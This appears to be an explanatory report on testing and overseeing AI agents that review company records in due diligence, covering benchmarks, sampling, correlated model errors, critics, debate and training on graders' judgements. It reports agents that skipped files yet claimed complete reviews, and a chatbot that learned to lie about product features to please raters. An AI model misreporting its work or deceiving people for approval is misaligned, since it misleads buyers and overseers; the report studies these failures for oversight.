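The best model on one test may do poorly on another. GPT-6 Astra came first on DeepFinance but 32nd in Vals AI's run of the legal benchmark, where it completed 7.1% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon led the legal run and came eighth on DeepFinance. The tests also used different software around the models, which may explain part of the change in rankings. Either way, a firm should not choose a diligence agent based on its ranking on a different kind of task.

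### Missing documents in real data rooms

A test can also use real data rooms in which lawyers have already found the problems. *Does It Tie Out?* (Colombo, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2025) did this with capitalization tables, which list who owns a company's shares and options. Before an investment or purchase closes, lawyers check every entry against signed agreements, board approvals and later amendments. The study used four anonymised start-ups, ranging from the first funding stage to a later round called Series B. Experienced legal professionals flagged the errors in advance, and an agent got credit only if it named both the right type of problem and the right evidence.

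The main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of reported problems that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent using GPT-5.1 scored 29% when it searched the documents again for each check, and 42% when it could work from facts that other software had already extracted. The researchers' system, built at the legal AI company Equall, scored 85%. It first extracts people, securities, dates and amounts from the whole data room, then links them into a history of events such as share issues, transfers and stock splits. It then uses fixed rules to calculate from that history who should own what, and compares the result with the company's table.

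The ordinary agent did reasonably well when two documents contradicted each other, but far worse when a document was missing or the table omitted someone's shares. If a search for a board approval returns nothing, either the approval doesn't exist or the search failed, and the agent has no easy way to tell which. Long chains of documents are also difficult, because an agent with a 95% chance of finding each document has only a 60% chance of finding all ten in a chain. The ordinary agent's F1 fell from 55% to 28% as the data rooms grew.

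Equall's 85% comes from four companies and a comparison that its own staff designed, so an independent group should repeat the test. GPT-5.1 is a 2025 model, and newer models may do better than 29%. Agents will probably struggle with missing documents for longer, because they search selectively. Harvey's low scores in data rooms that agents barely read are consistent with this.

Even an F1 score of 85% doesn't show how many issues the system missed. Recall could be as low as 74% if the system raised no false alarms, or as high as 100% if about a quarter of its alarms were false. That difference matters to a buyer worried about hidden liabilities.

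The answers here come from the lawyers' review, so if an agent found a real error that the lawyers had overlooked, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by inserting known errors into real data rooms that lawyers have checked. This would keep the confusion of real records and give a definite answer for each inserted error, although the rooms might contain other errors that nobody knew about.

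### Errors in the answer key

Test writers who plant an issue know what is wrong with the company, but they still have to write fair criteria for the report. Before Vals AI's November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have satisfied, about 0.2% of the criteria in the 120 tasks. But if each was in a different task, they made 17 tasks, or 14% of the test, impossible to complete. Mistakes by the AI judges have a similar effect. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, flawless work would meet all the criteria in only 54% of tasks with 62 criteria each (0.99⁶²).

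Audits of related benchmarks have found many such errors. In *VADE* (2026), reviewers confirmed substantive problems in 12 of 186 finance tasks, and in nine of those 12 the scoring required more than the question did. At least one of the two reviewers called the scoring unfair in ten tasks, but both did so in only two, so a third reviewer might well have found more.

The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter, reported a much worse result for FrontierFinance, a financial research benchmark by the company Samaya. The newsletter's writer read all 220 answer keys and judged 163 of them flawed, including 75 so badly flawed that a correct answer would fail. Because the writer competes with Samaya, two AI models from different developers then checked 73 of the suspect keys, mixed with 20 that had seemed sound, without knowing which were which. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 suspect keys and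 in five of the 20 others. One model rated 54 keys as flawed enough to fail a correct answer, and the other rated 29 that way. This is good evidence that many of the keys are flawed, but much weaker evidence of how many would fail a correct answer.

Such errors matter more as agents improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures on five benchmarks of agents that operate computers and found that 15.3% had been wrongly scored as failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* discusses a programming benchmark on which progress had slowed at around 80%. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 3.7% of criteria that Gemini 4 Argon failed may therefore not all be real mistakes, and a lawyer would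 need to check a sample to estimate how many are.

Wrong passes are more dangerous than wrong failures in diligence, and these audits reveal less about them. A judge may accept a vague sentence about "possible state tax exposure" as a report of the scale-maker's debt, even though no buyer would act on it. The lawyer checking the failures should check some of the passes too.

### What the tests leave out

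An agent that overlooks a planted issue has certainly missed something it could have found. A high score is weaker evidence that the agent will find real issues, because test authors plant only problems they can imagine. These are likely to be the ones lawyers already look for, so an agent may pass by learning the same list. A change in the law or a new kind of fraud could create liabilities that no test covered.

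The tests also consist mostly of reading. Harvey gives the agent a closed set of documents, and Hahn and colleagues switched off the tool for asking the user questions, so an agent could not have contacted anyone on Frank's customer list. A criterion could reward an agent for recommending such a check, but it would not show whether the agent could choose a sample, press a reluctant seller for access and interpret the replies.

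Real records are messier than most invented ones. Colombo and colleagues describe scans with missing pages, misleading file names, and several near-identical versions of a contract of which only one is in force. Harvey's rooms imitate real deals in industry, size and type of acquisition, but they may not be as messy. Some tests deliberately add difficulties. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses 70 consulting tasks with planted traps, on the grounds that clean inputs make professional research look easier than it is. The three agents tested did acceptable work on only about 13% to 16% of them.

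False alarms need more attention as well. If the criteria list only what a memo should contain, an agent can raise its score by reporting everything that looks faintly suspicious. In a real deal, specialists have to investigate each warning, and a false one may lead the buyer to pass up a good company. Test designers can discourage this by including folders, or whole data rooms, with nothing wrong in them and counting the alarms an agent raises there.

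The mix of issues affects the score too. Suppose an agent finds 95% of contract problems and 60% of compliance problems. Its recall is 84.5% on a test with 70% contract issues and 30% compliance issues, but 70.5% if the proportions are reversed. Claims records could help a firm choose realistic proportions, though they omit problems nobody discovered. The firm should also publish the recall for each type, since a single average would hide the agent's weakness in compliance.

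Several of the organisations behind these tests have a commercial interest in the results. Harvey sells legal AI and trains models on tasks like the ones it uses for testing. Keeping the test rooms out of training prevents an agent from memorising the answers, but the test and training rooms may still be built in similar ways, for example with issues hidden in similar places. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis ran the legal benchmark independently, though with Harvey's tasks and criteria. A model that Harvey trained on general legal tasks also improved on two benchmarks made by other companies, which it had not seen in training. This is some evidence that the training teaches more than the patterns in Harvey's own tasks. Nobody has yet reported testing the diligence agents on data rooms that someone other than Harvey built.

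### From test scores to later claims

No study has yet linked an agent's score on any of these tests to claims after closing. A study of that link would have the same problems with delays, sample sizes and model retirements as any other comparison based on claims. Scores on even a good test might be only weakly related to claims, because many claims concern breaches that no review could have found.

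For a quicker check, researchers could run the same agents on synthetic data rooms and on data rooms from old deals whose hidden problems have since surfaced. If the agents that found more planted issues also found more of the real ones, firms would have more reason to trust the synthetic tests. By the earlier formula, about 200 known problems would be enough to tell an agent with 80% recall from one with 90%. The comparison would still exclude problems that never surfaced, and buyers would have to agree to share their documents.

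The researchers would also have to prevent the agents from looking up what happened. The Agentic Analyst found that FrontierFinance let agents search the web as it stood in 2026 when answering questions dated 2024, including one about possible outcomes of that year's US presidential election. An agent reviewing Starwood's records with the same access could read about the hackers. Turning off web access would not erase what the model learned in training, so a fairer test would use obscure deals with the names removed.

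## Studies of checking a review before the outcome is known

Test data rooms show what kinds of issue an agent tends to miss, but not how many it missed in the deal a buyer is about to close. An overseer can estimate that number without waiting for an auditor, mainly by sampling what the agent marked clean, comparing two reviews of the same files, or planting errors among the real documents. All three methods depend on a person or a model recognising an error on sight, and experiments show that both often fail to do so.

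### Sampling the documents marked clean

Lawyers in large lawsuits have a similar problem when they must hand over every relevant document in a huge collection. After software or junior staff sort the files, the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded ones. They call the share that turns out to be relevant the elusion rate.

Suppose an agent reviews 5,000 documents and flags 200, and lawyers confirm that 120 of those reveal a problem. A lawyer then reads a random 385 of the 4,800 documents the agent marked clean and finds two more. The elusion rate is 2/385, or 0.52%, which suggests about 25 problem documents among the 4,800. The agent's estimated recall, the share of all problem documents that it flagged, is therefore 120/(120 + 25), or 83%. Because the sample turned up only two problem documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 4 missed documents to 87, which puts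 recall between 58% and 97%.

Sellers of document-review software often describe such a sample as having a margin of error of ±5% at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this phrase means only "a random sample of size 385". The margin also sounds more reassuring than it should, because 5% of the clean pile is 240 documents, twice as many as the agent correctly flagged.

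Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can give a false impression of perfect recall. If the lawyer had found no problems in the 385 documents, the pile could still contain about 35 problem documents. To rule out six or more with 95% confidence, the lawyer would have to read about 1,900 documents and find no problems.

Before sampling, the overseer should check that the agent opened the files it marked clean. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review tasks small enough to fit in each model's memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In four-fifths of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything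 missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The overseer can easily identify unopened files from the software's log, but not reliably from the agent's own account. The overseer can then send those files back for review and sample only the rest.

A harder problem is that an elusion test examines documents one at a time, so a lawyer who drew the scale-maker's shipping spreadsheet would see nothing wrong with it. The overseer could instead sample questions, such as whether the company files tax returns in every state it ships to, and have a lawyer answer each one from the whole data room. A question takes much longer to check than a document, so the sample would be smaller and the confidence interval wider.

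### Comparing two independent reviews

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate how many defects remain after two people have inspected a program, as *Context Engineering* (2026) describes. If the first review finds n₁ issues, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

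N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first review finds 40 issues and the second finds 30, including 24 of the first review's 40. This suggests that the second review finds 60% of issues. If its 30 findings are 60% of the total, the total is 50. Together the reviews found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different issues, so both missed about four.

The calculation assumes that the second review is no more likely to find issues the first review found than issues it missed. Suppose the company has 70 issues, and 20 of them appear only when someone compares documents that neither reviewer compared. The two reviews would still find 40 and 30 issues, with 24 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 50, which implies four unseen issues when there are 24.

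An experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) shows how large this error can be. It used 30 Korean-language documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 errors appeared in both reviews. The formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two models found 85 between them, so an overseer would conclude that about 17 were left, when there were actually 65.

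Fully independent reviews with the same success rates would have shared about 24 findings instead of 35. Those 11 extra shared findings were enough to make the formula's estimate of the remaining errors three-quarters too low. The exact numbers are uncertain because Song used software to match findings to errors without checking its accuracy by hand, and could not verify some of the Claude records. If the software failed to credit some correct findings, the reviews missed fewer than 65 errors.

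More reviews make the estimate more stable. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. With several reviews, a statistician can also allow for some issues being harder to find than others, but no formula can count issues that every reviewer is certain to miss. If two reviewers have different specialities, the estimate will be too high, since a tax lawyer and an employment lawyer will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in their own field. When both reviewers cover the same areas, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 20 unseen issues is then a good reason to keep looking, but there could be many more than the estimate suggests, so even a figure as low as four is a poor reason to stop.

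The second reviewer should also work from the documents rather than from the first reviewer's report. In an experiment in *VADE*, inspectors received a finished analysis along with its evidence. They fully found 57% of the defects that other workers had found by redoing the analysis from scratch, partly found others, and missed 32% entirely. Most of the missed defects could not be fixed without changing the main conclusion. Inspectors did worst when the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The comparison favours redoing the work, because it counts only defects found that way. Still, it suggests that a lawyer who checks an agent's memo by following its citations may miss serious errors.

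### How often different models make the same mistake

Reviews by models from different companies are less independent than a firm might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones will therefore reduce errors, but the two may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

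Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. This gives an overseer a reason to investigate when a single model disagrees with the rest, instead of accepting the majority answer.

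Researchers sometimes express shared errors as the number of independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula for that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and that adding judges after the fifth brought almost no benefit.

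Human errors are also correlated, but apparently less than models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

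None of these studies used data rooms, and most measured wrong answers, which may not behave like missed issues. In Song's experiment, which is closer to diligence, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and that difference could be chance. The benefit may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

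### Planting errors in live work

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener presses the alarm, a message appears saying that the threat was artificial. If not, the software records a miss and displays it to the screener. The airport can thus measure how often its screeners miss such items without waiting for an attack.

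A law firm could do the same with a copy of the seller's data room. Suppose it plants 20 issues and the agent finds 16 of them, along with 48 real ones. If the agent finds real issues at the same 80% rate, there are 60 in all and it has missed 12. With only 20 planted issues, the 95% interval for the agent's recall is 56% to 94%, so it may have missed anywhere from 3 to 37. The firm would need to keep a register of the planted issues and remove them before the memorandum reached the buyer's negotiators, who could otherwise demand a lower price over a debt that doesn't exist.

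Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two directly, using code that describes computer chips. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. The planted bugs typically changed one visible symbol, while the real ones came from code that another model had written and that looked right throughout. If the same ratio held in diligence, an agent that missed 2% of planted issues would miss about 6% of real ones. Firms could reduce the gap by planting copies of issues that agents or lawyers overlooked in earlier deals.

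Planting errors can also affect how carefully human checkers read. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A lawyer who expects frequent planted errors may likewise read more carefully than usual. That would be good for the deal, but the measured miss rate wouldn't apply to reviews without planted errors.

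### When professionals check the work of AI

Most firms rely on a lawyer to catch the agent's mistakes. The closest controlled study used debt-collection cases from California, where a lender can win by default if the borrower doesn't respond and the court finds the paperwork in order. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), researchers trained 66 law students to check case files against seven legal requirements and randomly assigned half the work to students with an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation with quotations linked to the original pages. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes for each.

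Students with the assistant were more accurate than unaided students by about 5.3 percentage points and took 26% less time per requirement. Going by the figures for individual requirements, they found 75 of 89 defects (84%), while unaided students found 67 (75%). Six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement, that the lender not ask for more than it did in its original complaint. For the debtor's address, they found one defect fewer than unaided students. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some.

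The time limit may account for some of the improvement, because the researchers counted any requirement a student hadn't reached as satisfied. A slow student would miss defects without ever looking at them. The students also knew which seven things to check in files that averaged about 55 pages, whereas diligence reviewers have far more material and have to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

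Experienced professionals did much worse on a task with no checklist. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one doctor corrected all four. 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest, which were four points off.

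People can catch errors that are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, reports that clinicians' editing reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces an obviously wrong word, but an agent's mistaken "no tax problem" reads as smoothly as a correct one.

People may also check better when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (accepting a machine's advice too readily) and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little stake in the answer, and the evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing their usual work. A lawyer who will sign the diligence report has more reason to be careful than an online worker in a study. But the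 doctors were also doing a familiar task, so familiarity is not enough.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In due diligence, a lawyer's greater confidence in a new tool therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fewer errors are getting through.

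Asking a lawyer to revise work with AI may also introduce errors. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a trial in which all participants used AI to revise a legal memo. Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. The result is hard to interpret because a memo that happened to score very high or very low the first time would probably move towards the average on a second marking anyway. One of the researchers adds in the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that the exercise was artificial because it divided the work into small tasks and supplied the legal materials. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI makes good lawyers worse.

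### AI critics and what is missing

A second AI system could look for errors in the first one's work that people miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also sometimes invented flaws. The most important question for due diligence is whether a critic can notice omissions, because a missed issue leaves nothing in the report to criticise.

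On current evidence, critics are much worse at noticing omissions than at spotting false statements. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers gave models lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong entries added and others with correct entries removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the additions but only 10% to 15% of the omissions. The largest model did somewhat better on omissions, but only by proposing many entries that didn't belong. The gap also appears in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), where the largest judge objected to 29.3% of worked solutions containing an invented fact but to only 4.7% of those with a step removed. It was reasonable to accept some of the solutions with a missing step, since a reader could infer it from the other steps.

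In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect errors in AI-written medical notes, which the judges could compare with a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and checked whether the judges gave the faulty note a lower score. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote of several judgements did not make the judges reliable enough at detecting omissions to be usable.

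The model did better when Fox and colleagues had it first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This replaces the vague question "is anything missing?" with many questions that have definite answers. One version detected 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete ones. Another detected 37%, with false alarms on 6.2%. On real notes from commercial products, the two versions flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with confirmed omissions, but also 22% and 44% of notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Some of the alarms on this second group may have been correct, because the earlier checks were not perfect. A firm would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own documents before relying on such a tool.

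In the scale-maker's case, a critic could list every state to which the company ships and check the report for a finding on sales tax in each. California would appear on the list, and the critic would see that the report covers only Nevada. This works only if the list comes from the company's records or a legal checklist, because a list built from the agent's report would also omit California.

Human checkers may not find omissions harder to catch than factual errors, as software does. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors who edited replies to patients caught the two about equally often, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. These rates are low, and the doctors saw only four faulty drafts, too few to settle whether people find omissions harder. Still, the results suggest using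 the lawyer's limited time to look for what may be missing, because software already does better at checking what is there.

### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Human judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

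Debate raised the judges' accuracy on questions with two options from 41.3% to 57.6%, which left them wrong more than 40% of the time. Weighted voting by several people raised accuracy further, to 65.3%. The judges started below half because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one, accuracy did not improve.

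The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

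*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less adversarial method, in which the systems narrow their disagreement to simple points a weaker judge can check. If two agents disagreed about the scale-maker's taxes, they might reduce the dispute to whether the company shipped goods to California and whether it filed a return there, both of which a lawyer could settle in minutes.

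Both methods need a disagreement to work from. If two agents independently report no tax problem, which is more likely when their errors are correlated, there is nothing to debate. An overseer can create a disagreement by assigning one agent to argue that the company owes tax somewhere, which gives that agent a reason to search the sales records. However, the agent will also argue for debts that don't exist. Nobody appears to have tested whether this finds more real issues in a data room than running a second review.

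### Experience without feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) can help assess whether to trust an experienced deal lawyer's intuition that an agent's review is complete. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposing views of expert intuition, but in this paper they agreed on two requirements for trusting it. The situation must contain regular, reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both requirements much better than stock pickers or long-range political forecasters.

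They also observed that the same professional can have expertise in one part of a job and little in another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. The same is probably true of deal lawyers. A junior lawyer who misreads a change-of-control clause hears about it from a partner the same week, and after hundreds of clauses learns to read them well. But the same lawyer may go a whole career without finding out about most of the tax debts they missed. After twenty years, they can be confident that a review is thorough even though they have had very little feedback to correct that judgment.

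California's debt cases show what can happen when reviewers rarely learn of their errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 cases in which a court had granted judgment. They found that 37 had errors the lender should have had to correct before judgment, four should have had smaller awards, and four should not have been granted at all. Fewer than 9% of borrowers in such cases respond to the lawsuit, so few can point out a mistake. Court staff also have only a few minutes per case, and the audit can't separate the effect of haste from that of missing feedback.

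Planted errors can supply some of the missing feedback. A lawyer who approves a false "no tax problem" and is told of the mistake within an hour gets the kind of prompt correction that Kahneman and Klein describe. This helps only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because a lawyer who practises on mismatched numbers will mainly get better at finding those.

### How a known outcome distorts the judgement

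When an error surfaces years later, someone has to decide whether the original reviewer should have found it, and knowing the outcome makes that harder. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by asking people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Readers who were told the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, and the knowledge still influenced their estimates.

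Hindsight bias affects how people judge negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told a second group that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% judged the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made almost no difference. Experiments listed in *Man and machine* (2026) found that professional judges are also susceptible.

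Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found it in students rating medical decisions and gambles, although students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) found it in experts too. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been harmed, in two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the harm was permanent.

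After the auditor's bill arrives, the scale-maker's shipping spreadsheet will look like an obvious clue, but before closing it was one of many files, most of them harmless. A specialist who knows about the debt may therefore blame the agent for missing something that few competent reviewers would have noticed. The opposite mistake is probably more common. Years will often pass without a complaint after a careless review, and outcome bias will make the review look careful.

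The best protection against hindsight bias is to have specialists judge the review before they learn what happened. A firm could give them several old data rooms, some with problems that later surfaced and some without, and ask what a competent reviewer should have reported in each. If the agent missed a debt and most specialists miss it too, that is little evidence that the agent is worse than a human reviewer, although the firm may still want an agent that can find such debts. The method is expensive because each specialist has to read the files from the beginning. It is also almost impossible to use on deals like Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Autonomy, which any specialist would recognise.

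## Training experiments that judge the work before the outcome is known

A developer who can't wait years for outcomes can train an agent on a judge's grades instead. The agent then does more of whatever earns high grades, including things that please the judge without helping the buyer. Because human and AI judges often overlook omissions, an agent could learn to write reports that only look complete. Experiments on other kinds of work show when such training goes wrong and what helps.

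### Satisfied customers, bad purchases

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see a table of three options with their prices and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer had to ask the chatbot about the features, and then chose one option or none.

For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons. A larger language model played the customer in two conversations and picked the more satisfying one, and the chatbot learned from these choices. The researchers separately calculated the customer's true utility, U:

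- U = 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- U = −1 if the purchase lacked the feature the customer needed;
- otherwise, U = (lowest price of a suitable option) / (price paid).

A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,250 for one, when another costs $1,000, therefore gets a utility of 0.8.

In the shopping setting, satisfaction rose throughout training while average utility fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, and in one conversation it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction also rose and utility fell in the other two settings.

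A diligence agent trained on the buyer's first impression could go wrong in the same way. A buyer eager to close may prefer a confident "no tax problem" to a list of doubts, and won't learn which was right until much later.

### Showing the judge what happened next

Liang and colleagues' remedy is hindsight simulation, which shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a grade:

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
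2. A simulated customer decides what to buy.
3. A simulator works out the result, for instance that the new television is not 8K.
4. The judge sees the result and only then says which of two conversations was better.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgements.

The simulated result must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Let s stand for the facts, such as the television's real resolution. The two kinds of grade then estimate different averages:

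immediate grade ≈ average of U, with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight grade ≈ average of U, with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

A chatbot can raise the first average by making the customer too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by leading the customer to a better choice, as long as the simulator never reads the conversation. A simulator that did read it might accept the false claim about 8K resolution and report a happy customer, which would reward the lie. If the simulator instead has its own facts wrong, the chatbot has no such reason to lie, though it may still learn to recommend the wrong product.

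With hindsight simulation, utility in the shopping setting rose during training and ended above zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios, half with each chatbot:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
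| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for oversight because people's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, although one had misled many of them. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide serious harm, but it covers only ten scenarios, and the facts the customers needed were mostly in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations.

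### What the simulator has to know

In the scale-maker's case, the agent reports no tax problem and a simulated buyer closes the deal. Within minutes, the simulator generates an auditor's bill for $800,000 that would take three years to arrive in a real deal, and the judge takes the bill into account when grading the report.

The simulator can do this only if it has information about the debt, which a test author who planted the debt can supply. A developer can also score a planted issue directly, but simulation also tests whether the report would change the buyer's decision. A vague remark about "possible state tax exposure" might satisfy a grader's checklist, but if the simulated buyer reads it and still pays full price, the buyer ends up owing the tax and the agent gets a bad grade.

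When nobody knows about the debt, the simulator has no good source for it. If it relies on the agent's report, it repeats the agent's mistake. If it reads the data room itself, it is a second reviewer and may overlook the same spreadsheet. It could invent debts at random, but the files would contain no trace of them, so a careful agent would miss them as often as a careless one. Hindsight simulation can therefore teach an agent to report known problems clearly, but not to find problems nobody has noticed.

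### Grading the steps

Process-based training rewards the agent for steps that a judge approves. For example, someone training an AI business adviser could reward it for decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor at the time, instead of waiting for the profits. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, gives this example and two reasons to prefer the approach. Outcomes of long-term decisions are expensive or impossible to collect, and an AI system has no reason to manipulate an outcome measure that nobody uses to train it.

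Most early evidence came from mathematics, where researchers knew the answers and could therefore compare the two methods. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used primary-school problems. Models that learned from full human solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, compared with 23.5% for models that learned only from final answers. The difference in reasoning was larger. When the final answer was correct, the best model trained directly on final answers still made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of problems, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model.

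An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it reports "no tax problem" without checking and the company happens to owe nothing. Outcome-based training would reward that review, but a judge who examined the agent's steps could catch the missing check.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. An AI judge trained on those labels then chose the best of many solutions to each test problem, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained only on final answers. Step labels can therefore produce a better judge, but the experiment did not test what happens when a model trains on that judge's scores.

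Both studies also relied on known correct answers, which diligence lacks while problems are still hidden. Uesato and colleagues showed their labellers a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues used the known final answers to find convincing wrong solutions, then sent those for labelling. Nobody can pick out convincing but wrong reviews of a data room before its problems surface, so the results in mathematics may overstate how well a diligence judge would do.

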